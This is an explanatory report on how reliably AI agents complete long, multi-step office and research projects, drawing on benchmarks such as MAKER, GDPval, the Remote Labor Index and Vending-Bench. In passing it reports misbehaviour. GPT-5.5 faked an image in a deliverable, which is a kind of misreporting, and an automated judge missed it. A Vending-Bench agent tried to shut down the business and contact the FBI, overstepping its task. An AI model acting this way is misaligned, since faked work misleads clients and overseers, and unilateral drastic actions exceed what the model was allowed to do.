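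The models' accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on, so a constant error rate can't explain the failures. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. When the history was fully correct, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more mistakes the models made next, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*. They suggest that models learn in training to produce the most likely continuation of a text, which for a text full of mistakes is another mistake. Using a larger model reduced the loss of accuracy caused by a long history, but not the loss caused by errors in it.

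Self-conditioning would make a long project even harder than *p*ⁿ implies, and it may also affect realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed agent runs and judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, and a third to a half on two other benchmarks, looked like self-conditioning. They admit such judgements are subjective.

Reasoning before answering removed the effect, at least in the Qwen3 models tested, which were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Without it, none of the models tested could reliably add more than about six numbers at once. The next table shows how many additions the leading models of 2025 could do in one turn with at least 80% success. The last column gives the implied accuracy per addition, assuming errors are independent and equally likely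 at every step.

| Model | Additions in one turn | Implied accuracy per addition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5 could add 18 times as many numbers as Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its implied accuracy is less than 0.2 percentage points higher. A test of single additions would barely have distinguished the two models.

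A short program could do this task perfectly, and an agent with tools would probably write one. The test is therefore more informative about models than about agents, and Sinha and colleagues describe success at it as necessary but not sufficient for long work in the real world. The fixes they tried are more relevant to office projects. Telling models to recheck their total each turn had mixed results, as some models filled their context windows and others made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. Taking a majority vote among several answers helped only slightly. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped much more, because the only earlier information it needed was the latest total.

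### A million moves without an error

A system called MAKER combines a short history with voting. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested it on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks temporarily. The player may move only one disk at a time and never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

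Meyerson and colleagues note that leading reasoning models could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but almost never with many more. Some researchers took this as evidence that the models can't really reason. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers a simpler explanation, that small random errors accumulate. When models in its experiments were given an explicit method for a ten-disk puzzle, their failures fitted this pattern.

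MAKER gives each move to a separate agent. The agent receives the rules, a strategy that always works, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It replies with one move and the resulting position, which go to the next agent. No agent receives the earlier history, so it can't copy mistakes from it.

Several agents work on each move, and the system accepts an answer when it is *k* votes ahead of every other answer. Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, and all wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case. If *k* is 3, the right answer might win by 5 votes to 2. A particular sequence of votes that ends this way has probability *p*⁵(1 − *p*)². Swapping right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins by 5 to 2, with probability *p*²(1 − *p*)⁵. The sequence with the right winner is (*p* / (1 − *p*))³ times as likely. This ratio is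 the same for every such pair of sequences, whatever the final score, so the odds that the right answer wins are

(*p* / (1 − *p*))ᵏ

Voting until one answer leads by *k* votes raises the odds of a correct step to the power *k*. An agent that is right 95% of the time has odds of 19 to 1. Requiring a lead of two votes raises them to 361 to 1, and a lead of three to 6,859 to 1.

This method needs fairly few extra votes. Each vote increases the right answer's lead by 2*p* − 1 on average, or 0.9 votes when *p* is 95%, so reaching a lead of *k* takes about *k* / 0.9 votes. The table shows the effect on chains of different lengths.

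| Lead required | Average votes per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Success over 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 | 36% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 2 | 2.2 | 95% | 6% | Almost 0% |
| 3 | 3.3 | 99.7% | 86% | Almost 0% |
| 4 | 4.4 | Over 99.9% | 99% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 5.6 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 65% |
| 6 | 6.7 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 98% |

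Each increase of one in the lead makes errors about 19 times rarer, allowing a chain about 19 times as long. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, *s*, and the total number of votes grows in proportion to *s* × log *s*. In the table, the longest chain has more than a million steps, about 52,000 times as many as the 20-step chain, but needs only three times as many votes per step.

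This works only if each agent does few steps at a time. An agent that did 100 steps at a time, with 95% reliability per step, would get them all right in only 0.6% of attempts. It would need about 170 attempts on average to produce one correct sequence, and the vote requires several matching ones. Meyerson and colleagues show that the cost grows exponentially with the number of steps each agent does.

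The actual run used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without built-in reasoning, and required a lead of three. The model's short replies were wrong on the order of once in 1,000 moves. At exactly that rate, a lead of two would solve the whole puzzle 35% of the time, and a lead of three would solve it 99.9% of the time. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

#### Discarding suspect answers

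The formula assumes that agents make mistakes independently. To make mistakes more independent, MAKER discards replies that are unusually long or in the wrong format and generates new ones. About 10% of replies longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, because the model tended to repeat itself after a mistake in its reasoning. Such long replies were rare, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate. But it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, and voting is least likely to correct those errors.

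A few moves remained difficult for no obvious reason. One took 18 votes because agents kept mistaking the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. The right answer eventually won, but if most agents had made the same mistake on even one move, the solution would have failed.

Shared errors may also explain why voting worked so much better in MAKER than for Sinha and colleagues, who gave every voter the same long history, including any earlier mistakes. MAKER gave its voters only the current position.

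#### What the puzzle supplied

Meyerson and colleagues distinguish *execution* (carrying out a plan) from *insight* (thinking of one). They tested only execution. Every prompt included the strategy, the steps were all of one kind, and a few lists of numbers described everything that mattered about the current state. Every move had exactly one right answer, so the system could count votes by looking for identical replies.

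The quarterly sales report has few steps like this. Two good summaries of the quarter won't match word for word, so something has to judge whether they agree, and that judgement can be wrong too. Nobody knows at the start how many steps the report will take. Some actions also can't be repeated. For example, an agent can compare ten drafts of an e-mail to finance but can send only one.

Shared misunderstandings are a worse problem. Suppose the notes on a data file are ambiguous, and 60% of agents count the refunds twice. Voting then makes the right answer less likely to win. Its chance falls from 40% with a single vote to 23% if an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, and to 8% if it needs a lead of six. The wrong figure would also look more certain because it had won a vote.

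Meyerson and colleagues have begun to let agents divide up the work themselves. In a small experiment, agents voted on how to break a multiplication into simpler parts and how to combine the results. With enough votes, they multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and six-digit numbers with about 95% success. Letting agents divide the work relaxes one of the conditions, but multiplication still has a single right answer.

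### Proofs and programs

Voting works only if agents are more likely to agree on the right answer than on a wrong one. This agreement is unnecessary if a program can recognise a correct result. The program rejects every failed attempt, so an agent that succeeds at a step one time in ten needs ten attempts on average.

Mathematicians have such a program in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. In 2026, Claude agents used it to write a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Anthropic reports that the agents worked for eleven days, largely autonomously. They wrote the intermediate statements, checked one another's statements and proved them. People occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but they wrote only one line of Lean, the statement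 of the theorem.

The agents worked on Prove2Me, a platform built by a group at Columbia University. According to DAPLab (2026), the proof required 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean. With a 99.9% chance of getting each theorem right and no checking, the agents would have had practically no chance of getting them all right. Because Lean checked each proof, the agents could retry the ones that failed, and errors did not carry over into later proofs.

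The platform also recorded which theorems depended on which others, so agents could work in parallel. Anthropic found this especially helpful against memory loss during long work. Each theorem also had a plain-language description, so agents could find and reuse one another's results. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a later run in which 1,000 agents reproduced a formal proof of the theorem with general tools and a shared database.

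This is strong evidence that errors need not multiply in long AI work. The project would normally take people years. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, told The Next Web that the result reveals nothing about mathematics but a great deal about what formalisation can now do (*The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it in 11 days*). The agents largely followed Andrew Wiles's existing proof, so they didn't have to discover the main argument.

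Another advantage of a formal proof is that a person needs to check only that the final theorem means what it should. Lean can't check whether an intermediate theorem is the one a mathematician would have wanted, but a badly chosen one can only waste effort, because the final theorem must still follow from what the agents have proved. Fermat's theorem takes one line of code to state, but nobody can specify what makes a sales report right that briefly.

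Software falls in between. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents, working without active human intervention, wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000. The resulting compiler is 100,000 lines long and can build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor. Building Linux is a demanding test, and agents can repeat it as often as needed. But a program that passes every available test can still fail in a case the tests don't cover.

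### Documents that nobody checks

No tool checks ordinary documents the way Lean checks proofs. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how much damage models do when they edit the same document many times. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional fields and uses real documents such as recipes, subtitles and a non-profit's accounts.

Judging each edit would have required experts, so the researchers chose edits that a model can reverse. For example, a model splits the accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file, sorted by date. A perfect model would end up with the original. After ten round trips, or 20 edits, a program compares the result with the original. It scores the content instead of the wording, so changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms doesn't lower the score, but changing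 it to 800 grams lowers it a lot.

The next table gives the scores of the three best models and the older GPT-4o. A large failure is a loss of at least 10 points in one round trip.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with at least one large failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 81% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 73% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 72% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 15% | 96% |

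A few large failures caused about 80% of the damage, and many round trips were nearly perfect. These failures don't seem to occur at random. Claude Opus 4.6 had a large failure on the first round trip in 14% of its runs. If the risk had stayed constant, 77% of its runs would have had one by the tenth round trip, but only 50% did. Some documents or edits are evidently much harder than others, just as some of METR's tasks are.

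The amount of damage depended heavily on the kind of document. In Python code, 17 of the 19 models did almost none, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, kept its score at 98% or more in only 11 of the 52 fields. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while stronger ones mostly altered it, which is harder to notice.

A second model may also miss errors. When Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge how far two versions of a document differed, its ratings were only moderately related to the researchers' own scores. The four GPT models they tested lost another 6 points on average when given tools to edit files and run code, although the tool setup was basic.

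These results slightly understate how well AI could do in a firm. Few projects involve rewriting a whole document 20 times, and a careful firm would keep the original and add checks suited to the document. For example, a short script could confirm that sorting the entries in a set of accounts hasn't changed the total. The models have also been improving quickly. GPT-5.4 came out 16 months after the version of GPT-4o in the table, and there are stronger models now. But the study shows that a model can produce excellent results after two edits and still seriously damage a document after 20 if nothing catches the errors in between.

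### Teams of agents

Agents could also check one another. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Google researchers, compared single agents with teams on six benchmarks, giving both the same tools and the same total computation. In some teams, agents worked separately and a program joined their results. In others, a coordinating agent reviewed the work, or the agents debated it.

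Teams of agents did best on work that divides into separate parts. On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 35% for single agents. On a planning game in which each move depends on the ones before, single agents succeeded 57% of the time and teams between 17% and 35%. Across all the benchmarks, using a team had close to zero effect on average.

In the study by Kim and colleagues, separate agents failed 63% of the time, or 1.2 times as often as single agents, which failed 53% of the time. Teams with a coordinator failed about as often as single agents. The study also reports that separate agents amplify errors 17.2 times and teams with a coordinator 4.4 times. Kim and colleagues derived these two figures from records of the agents' work, as an estimate of the extra computation that poor coordination causes. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*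 (2026) cites both alongside a theorem about how often teams fail, but they can't be ratios of failure rates, since even 4.4 times the single agents' rate would be more than 100%. Once the researchers accounted for other differences between the teams, error amplification had no clear effect on success.

Teams whose agents reviewed one another's work made about 23% fewer factual errors, a more useful result for long projects. The reduction reached 31% on financial analysis, where agents could compare numbers. Review helped, but it fell far short of the near-certain detection that Lean provides. The study also gave each team an average of only 4,800 tokens per attempt, which left little room for thorough checking, whereas the agents that proved Fermat's theorem worked for eleven days.

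### When the checker misses errors

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* describes a coordinator that catches a fixed share, *d*, of errors. This assumption shows why retries eventually stop helping. Suppose an agent does each step correctly 95% of the time, and a checker accepts every correct result but catches only 80% of the wrong ones. When the checker rejects a result, the agent tries again.

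The first attempt is right 95% of the time. It is wrong and caught 4% of the time, and wrong but accepted 1% of the time. A second attempt can fix only the 4%, which raises the chance of a correct step to 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.95 = 98.8%. With unlimited attempts, the chance that the accepted result is correct is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)) = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2) = 98.96%

The checker has already accepted the remaining errors, so more retries will not fix them. The chance of success over a 100-step chain is as follows.

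| Attempts allowed per step | Checker catches 80% of errors | Checker catches 99% | Checker catches all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 30% | 74% | 78% |
| 3 | 35% | 94% | 99% |
| 4 | 35% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| Unlimited | 35% | 95% | 100% |

With the weakest checker, nearly all the benefit comes from the first retry. After that, only a better checker or a better agent helps much. A checker that catches 80% of errors allows a chain about five times as long with the same chance of success, and one that catches 99% allows a chain about 100 times as long. Removing 23% of errors, as the teams in Google's study did, would raise the chance of completing 100 steps from 0.6% to only about 2%.

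Adding another checker helps if it notices different errors. Two independent checkers that each catch 80% of errors would together catch 96%, but two copies of the same model probably miss many of the same errors. The example's assumption that each new attempt has a fresh 95% chance of being right is also optimistic. An agent that double-counts the refunds because it misunderstood the file will probably do so again. So in the earlier example of a person and an AI with equal skill at single steps, their catch rates matter more than how many times each can try.

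A real project would mix steps that software can check with steps it can't. For the sales report, a script can confirm that the regions add up to the company's total and that no sale appears twice. It can't easily confirm that finance sent the right file, that returns belong in the month of sale, or that the fall in the north is what the director needs to hear. If 90 of 100 steps had a perfect check and unlimited retries, and the other ten had no check, an agent with 95% reliability per step would finish the report correctly 60% of the time. A checker that caught 80% of the errors in those ten steps would raise this to 90%.

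## What tests of whole office projects show

Nobody has measured per-step reliability or catch rates for most office work, so calculations like these can't show how often an agent would deliver the sales report. A more direct method is to give agents whole assignments and have someone judge the results. These tests differ mainly in how much of a project they leave to the AI. In the least demanding ones, the AI has to produce a single document and is given everything it needs. In others, it has to complete a whole commissioned project or run a small business for months.

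### Single deliverables

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, compared AI models with professionals in 44 occupations. The researchers recruited experts with an average of 14 years' experience, who wrote tasks based on their past work and did each task themselves. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the professional's result with the AI's, without being told which was which. The main results cover 220 tasks.

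The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. Two equally good professionals would each do at least as well as the other in at least half of comparisons, so this was close to parity. OpenAI later reported about 71% for GPT-5.2, which it released in December 2025. When other experts rated GPT-5's losing deliverables, they most often called them acceptable but weaker, and about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic".

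Checking whether the AI's work is good enough still takes human time. Professionals took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review the AI's attempt. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%. If a professional reviews its work and redoes the task in the other 61% of cases, the average time is about 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 355 minutes, plus a few minutes for the model to run. This saves only about a tenth of the time. With a win rate of 71%, the average would be about 226 minutes.

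GDPval doesn't test most of what distinguishes a project from a task. Each request contains the full context, and the AI can't ask questions. In a side experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where in the files to find particular data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

The tasks may also be shorter than the experts estimated. Their median estimate was five hours, but later annotations in *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) put the median at 2.34 hours.

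### A simulated company

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents in a simulated software company with internal websites for code, documents, project tracking and chat. Language models play the agent's colleagues. The 175 tasks cover programming, project management, personnel, finance and other office work, and some require the agent to get information from a colleague. Programs check whether the agent has reached each task's checkpoints, with help from a language model where the result is hard to check automatically. The researchers lacked the resources to test people on the same tasks.

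In the first round of tests, the best agent finished 24% of the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a newer version of the same scaffold, finished 30.3%. Agents did worse at administration and finance than at programming, although many people would find programming harder. The administrative and finance tasks often involve collecting information from several people and entering it in a spreadsheet, as the analyst does for the sales report.

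Some failures had little to do with professional skill. One agent asked a colleague whom it should introduce itself to next, got a name, and stopped without contacting that person. Another couldn't find the right person in the chat program, so it renamed a different user.

The scoring makes it possible to work out how much agents lose between doing the parts and finishing the whole. Each task has a number of points, and an agent's score is

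0.5 × (share of points earned) + 0.5 × (1 if it finished the task, otherwise 0)

Gemini 2.5 Pro finished 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3% on average. This score is the average of the share of points earned and the share of tasks finished, so the model earned 2 × 39.3 − 30.3 = 48.3% of the points. Finished tasks account for 30.3 percentage points of this. The other 18 came from the 69.7% of tasks it didn't finish, where it earned only about 26% of the available points on average.

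Most of the unfinished tasks were thus far from complete. This fits METR's finding that agents tend to fail repeatedly at particular tasks, and fits less well with the idea that they make only one mistake in otherwise correct work. But an agent that gets stuck at an early checkpoint may be unable to reach later ones, so a single mistake could also produce a very low score.

### Assignments within a larger project

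*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) is based on whole projects in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Teams of professionals spent five to ten days acting out each project, with one person playing the customer. They sent e-mails, did research and produced spreadsheets and slide decks. The resulting 33 simulated workplaces contain an average of 166 files each.

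The agents are given 480 separate assignments set within these projects, rather than whole projects to carry out. Each assignment takes a professional one to two hours. In one, the agent has to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio, using the share price from a valuation model and the earnings from the annual accounts. It must find both figures itself and can't ask for clarification. Experts wrote an average of four criteria for each assignment, and an agent passes only if it meets them all. Vidgen and colleagues had other experts do 96 of the assignments to check that they were feasible, but did not publish a human pass rate.

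Gemini 3 Flash did best in the first results, meeting 39.5% of the criteria on average and passing 24.0% of the assignments. If it had met each criterion independently with a probability of 39.5%, it would have passed only about 11%. The criteria it met were therefore concentrated in some of the assignments, and multiplying the success rates for individual criteria underestimated how often it passed a whole assignment.

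Each agent attempted every assignment eight times. Gemini 3 Flash passed 13% of the assignments every time, failed 63% every time and had mixed results on the rest. If a perfect checker had picked out a successful attempt whenever there was one, the model would have completed 37%. Retrying helps with inconsistent work, but most of the model's failures were on assignments it never passed.

Newer models earn much more partial credit but still leave many assignments unfinished. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists partial-credit and full-completion scores for current models on 122 long professional workflows. The following table compares these scores with those from the two earlier tests.

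| Test | Model | Average credit for parts | Finished in full | Finished in full as a share of credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 30% | 63% |
| APEX-Agents | Gemini 3 Flash | 40% | 24% | 61% |
| APEX-Agents | GPT-5.2 | 39% | 23% | 59% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Claude Opus 5.5 | 72% | 43% | 61% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Gemini 4 Carbon | 77% | 46% | 59% |

The figures in the last column are probably similar partly by coincidence, because each test divides its tasks differently. Splitting the same assignments into more criteria could raise partial credit without changing how many assignments an agent finishes. The table still shows how misleading partial credit can be. Gemini 4 Carbon gets more than three-quarters of the credit but leaves more than half of the workflows unfinished.

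### Commissioned projects

The projects in the *Remote Labor Index* come closest to this report's definition. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought 240 pieces of finished work for the index, mostly from freelancers on Upwork. Each project includes a written brief, the files needed and the professional's result. The professionals spent a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours on a project, and the median price was $200.

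An agent gets the brief and files and has to produce everything the client ordered. Three evaluators then judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's, and the majority decides. Mazeika and colleagues chose this overall judgement after trying detailed checklists and finding that a deliverable could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

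In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. The researchers found more than one problem in many of the agents' deliverables.

| Problem | Share of deliverables |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between parts | 14.8% |

One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. Others produced several views of a house, but the views looked like different houses. A person would notice such faults at once, and Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents' inability to check and correct their own work. This is good evidence that how often agents catch their own mistakes matters in practice, at least for visual work.

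Later tests gave agents more opportunity to check their work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a second agent now reviews each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the first revises it until the reviewer is satisfied or the budget runs out. Agents also get up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects with this set-up, and Claude Opus 4.8 8.3%. This difference suggests that better set-ups were not the only reason for progress.

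By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The best result had risen from 6 of the 240 projects to about 99 in just over a year. This score understates how the model compares with freelancers, because evaluators compare its work with the original professional's. If a second, equally good freelancer did the same projects, evaluators might well prefer the original in many cases, so an agent could match a typical freelancer with a score well below 100%.

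Evaluators in the original study spent an average of only 11.4 minutes on each comparison. They could easily spot a corrupted file but might miss an error in a plausible spreadsheet. The researchers rechecked every early success, which was easy when there were so few.

Using AI to evaluate the work makes this problem worse. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that matched human evaluators on older AI models, but it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that should have come from its 3D model. Noticing this required inspecting the 3D model in the right program. An AI judge that can't use the program as well as a professional will miss some of the same faults as the agent it is checking.

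### Running a business for months

In some tests, agents have an ongoing job instead of a deliverable to finish. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave agents $500 and a simulated vending machine. The agents had to order products by e-mail, set prices, restock the machine and pay a daily fee of $2. Each task is easy, so the test mainly measures whether an agent can keep doing them sensibly for a long time. An agent's score is the value of its cash and stock at the end.

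Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs. The only person who tried the test spent five hours on it and finished with $844. But in its worst run, Claude sold nothing and ended with $476. Every model tested went badly wrong in some runs.

In one of Claude's runs, the agent thought its orders had arrived when they hadn't yet, so it couldn't restock the machine. It then decided that the business had failed and tried to close it. When it was still charged the daily fee, it tried to contact the FBI. Such breakdowns did not usually begin when the context window filled up, so running out of memory was probably not the main cause. One mistaken belief spoiled many later decisions, which fits the argument that errors multiply.

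In a similar test called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, had Claude run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop lost money. Claude sold some goods for less than they had cost and let employees talk it into discounts. The shop did better in a second phase, which used newer models and improved tools.

A larger business can be difficult to run even with simulated customers, who don't haggle in this way. *AutoVend* (2026) tests agents on a network of vending machines that share a warehouse, where every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five agents did worse than a simple program that managed stock by fixed rules. This result is recent, from October 2026, though the program had an advantage over agents that can lose track of what they are doing.

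### One generation of models on different tests

GPT-5 took three of these tests, so its results show how one model's success changes with the amount of work. It won 39% of its comparisons on GDPval, passed 18% of the assignments in APEX-Agents and completed 1.7% of the freelance projects. GPT-5.2 scored about 71%, 23% and 2.5%. In the last months of 2025, AI therefore got much better at single deliverables but hardly improved at whole projects.

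The gap between single tasks and whole projects narrowed in 2026. GPT-5.2 was about 28 times as likely to match a professional on a GDPval task as on a freelance project. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the freelance projects, so its ratio would be at most 2.4 even if it matched professionals on every GDPval task. In percentage points, the gap fell from about 68 to at most 59.

These comparisons exaggerate how much of the gap comes from having to finish a whole project. GDPval covers occupations such as law, finance and nursing, while many of the freelance projects are videos, architectural drawings, games or 3D models. Evaluators of the freelance projects also know which version is the professional's, which GDPval hides. The freelance tests gave newer models more time and better scaffolds than GPT-5 had.

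### Length or file formats?

The Center for AI Safety found that AI agents' success rates on freelance projects were flat or rose slightly with the time a professional had needed, which suggests that longer work is not simply harder for AI. Agents needed only minutes for some digital art and programming that would take people hours, but they failed at transcribing music and testing real-time games, which skilled people do quickly.

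Patwardhan and colleagues found the opposite on GDPval, where models did best on tasks under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. The longer tasks may have differed in other ways, such as requiring more files or a more elaborate layout, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

Claude Opus 4.5 passed only 18% of the assignments in APEX-Agents, although experts needed an average of 1.37 hours for the ones they tried. METR's curve for the same model implies a success rate of about two-thirds on self-contained programming tasks of that length. Something other than length must explain the difference, such as the need to find the right information among many files or grading criteria that allow no small mistakes.

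File requirements explain only a small part of the failures in APEX-Agents. Three of the best models tested scored between 4.9 and 7.2 percentage points lower when they had to create or edit a file than when they could answer in a message, but only 58 of the 480 assignments required a file.

They matter far more in the Remote Labor Index, which contains little ordinary office writing. Mazeika and colleagues excluded all content writing projects because AI could already do many of them. The early successes were mostly in audio, images, reports and simple data visualisations. GPT-5 even completed more projects through typed commands (1.7%) than by controlling a screen, mouse and keyboard (0.8%).

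Anthropic's scores for four recent models help to separate some of these skills. The knowledge-work score in the table is the share of rubric criteria that a model satisfies.

| Model | Knowledge work | Using a computer | Reading charts | Freelance projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 61.5% | 83.5% | 44.8% | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52.0% | 79.5% | 71.0% | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.2% | 87.2% | 64.4% | 21.3% |
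| Claude Fable 5.2 | 66.1% | 89.3% | 73.4% | 41.3% |

Fable 5.2 completed more than twice the share of freelance projects that Fable 5.1 did. Its scores rose by only about five or six percentage points on knowledge work and computer use, but by almost 29 on chart reading. Better vision may have helped it complete more projects, but can't be enough on its own, because GPT-6 Astra reads charts nearly as well as Fable 5.2 and completes only half as many projects.

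Another likely reason for the increase is that Fable 5.2 is better at design. Anthropic calls it its best model for 3D objects, hardware and motion graphics, which many of the freelance clients wanted. If better design explains part of the increase, that part came from learning to do certain tasks, not from coordinating whole projects better. This would support the view that competence at single tasks carries over to whole projects, since a model that became able to do the tasks could often complete the project.

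AI's success rates on freelance projects were flat across projects that took people different numbers of hours. Long chains of steps could still be harder than short ones, because the hours a project takes a person don't measure how many of its steps depend on earlier ones. The MIT results on text-based tasks have the same limitation. Testing whether longer chains are harder would require projects that differ in the number of dependent steps and in little else.

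### What the tests leave out

In all these tests, the people who set the work decide in advance what counts as success. In the Remote Labor Index, the professional who did each project also supplied its brief and input files, so these contain enough information to complete the project. The sales director, by contrast, may not know what the report should cover until reading in a draft that returns are rising in the north. None of the tests has a client who changes the goal after seeing a draft and then judges whether the agent has revised the right parts.

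The tests also involve few other people. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require teamwork or contact with a client. The colleagues in TheAgentCompany are language models, with no deadlines of their own and no reason to hide a mistake in their figures. For APEX-Agents, Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers, who spent 47% of their working time on core activities such as analysis and drafting. Communication and meetings took another 28%, and an agent could pass every assignment without being tested on much of that work.

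The tests also lack the context that builds up over months of work. Vending-Bench simulates months of business, but its agents manage one machine with twelve slots and send at most 2,000 messages. Agents in APEX-Agents must search the records of a project that lasted days, and those files contain everything they need. An analyst on a real project may need to remember why the department rejected last year's definition of revenue when nobody wrote the reason down.

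Leaving out parts of real office work can make these tests harder for AI. An analyst who receives a vague request can ask the director what it means. Agents in APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index aren't allowed to ask questions, so they have to guess. An agent that fails because it guessed wrong might have succeeded in an office where someone would answer.

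## What records of real work inside companies show

Companies that use agents every day also have records of work that nobody designed as a test. The requests can be vague, the files are wherever colleagues left them, and someone needs the result. AI companies have published the most detailed of these records, mostly about their own researchers.

### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers hand over

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimated how often coding agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents therefore still fail or need help on most tasks that would take a person two to eight hours.

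Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article about the report.

| Kind of work | Tasks completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
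| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

An agent that monitors a training run watches a set of known measurements and reports when something looks wrong. Code for running finished models has to fit into a large existing system, where a small mistake can slow the whole system down. Task length may also explain part of the spread, since monitoring tasks could be shorter.

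TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories of work between August and October. The rates were 69% for communication tasks, 58% for analysis tasks and 43% for tasks that involved building research infrastructure. Communication and analysis are closest to what an analyst does for a sales report. Agents did worse on the technical work here, whereas in TheAgentCompany, the simulated software firm, they did better at programming than at administration and finance.

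#### How OpenAI estimates success

OpenAI described its basic method in an earlier post, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), and updated it for the November report. An AI agent examines the tasks that researchers gave to coding agents, looks for evidence of what happened, and judges whether each one succeeded. OpenAI sorts the tasks by the estimated time a person would have taken. It excludes tasks with uncertain outcomes, and its chart of monthly success rates omits any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

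The method covers thousands of ordinary requests, but its results depend on the evidence available to the classifier. A crash is clear evidence that a program failed, but a memo may mislead its readers without anyone recording it. TechRadar reports that apparently finished assignments can contain mistakes that take a lot of work to correct. If a researcher finds such a mistake a week later, the classifier may already have counted the task as a success.

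OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which could account for a large part of a rise in the average. Suppose researchers gave agents equal numbers of monitoring tasks and tasks that involve code for running models. At the rates in the table, agents would complete 52% of them. If monitoring grew to three-quarters of the total, the average would rise to 65.5% even if the agents had not improved.

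The change could also have hidden some progress. According to the September post, researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks than before. If they also chose harder tasks within each range of lengths, the success rates would understate how much the agents had improved. The published averages can't show which effect was larger.

#### How often people step in

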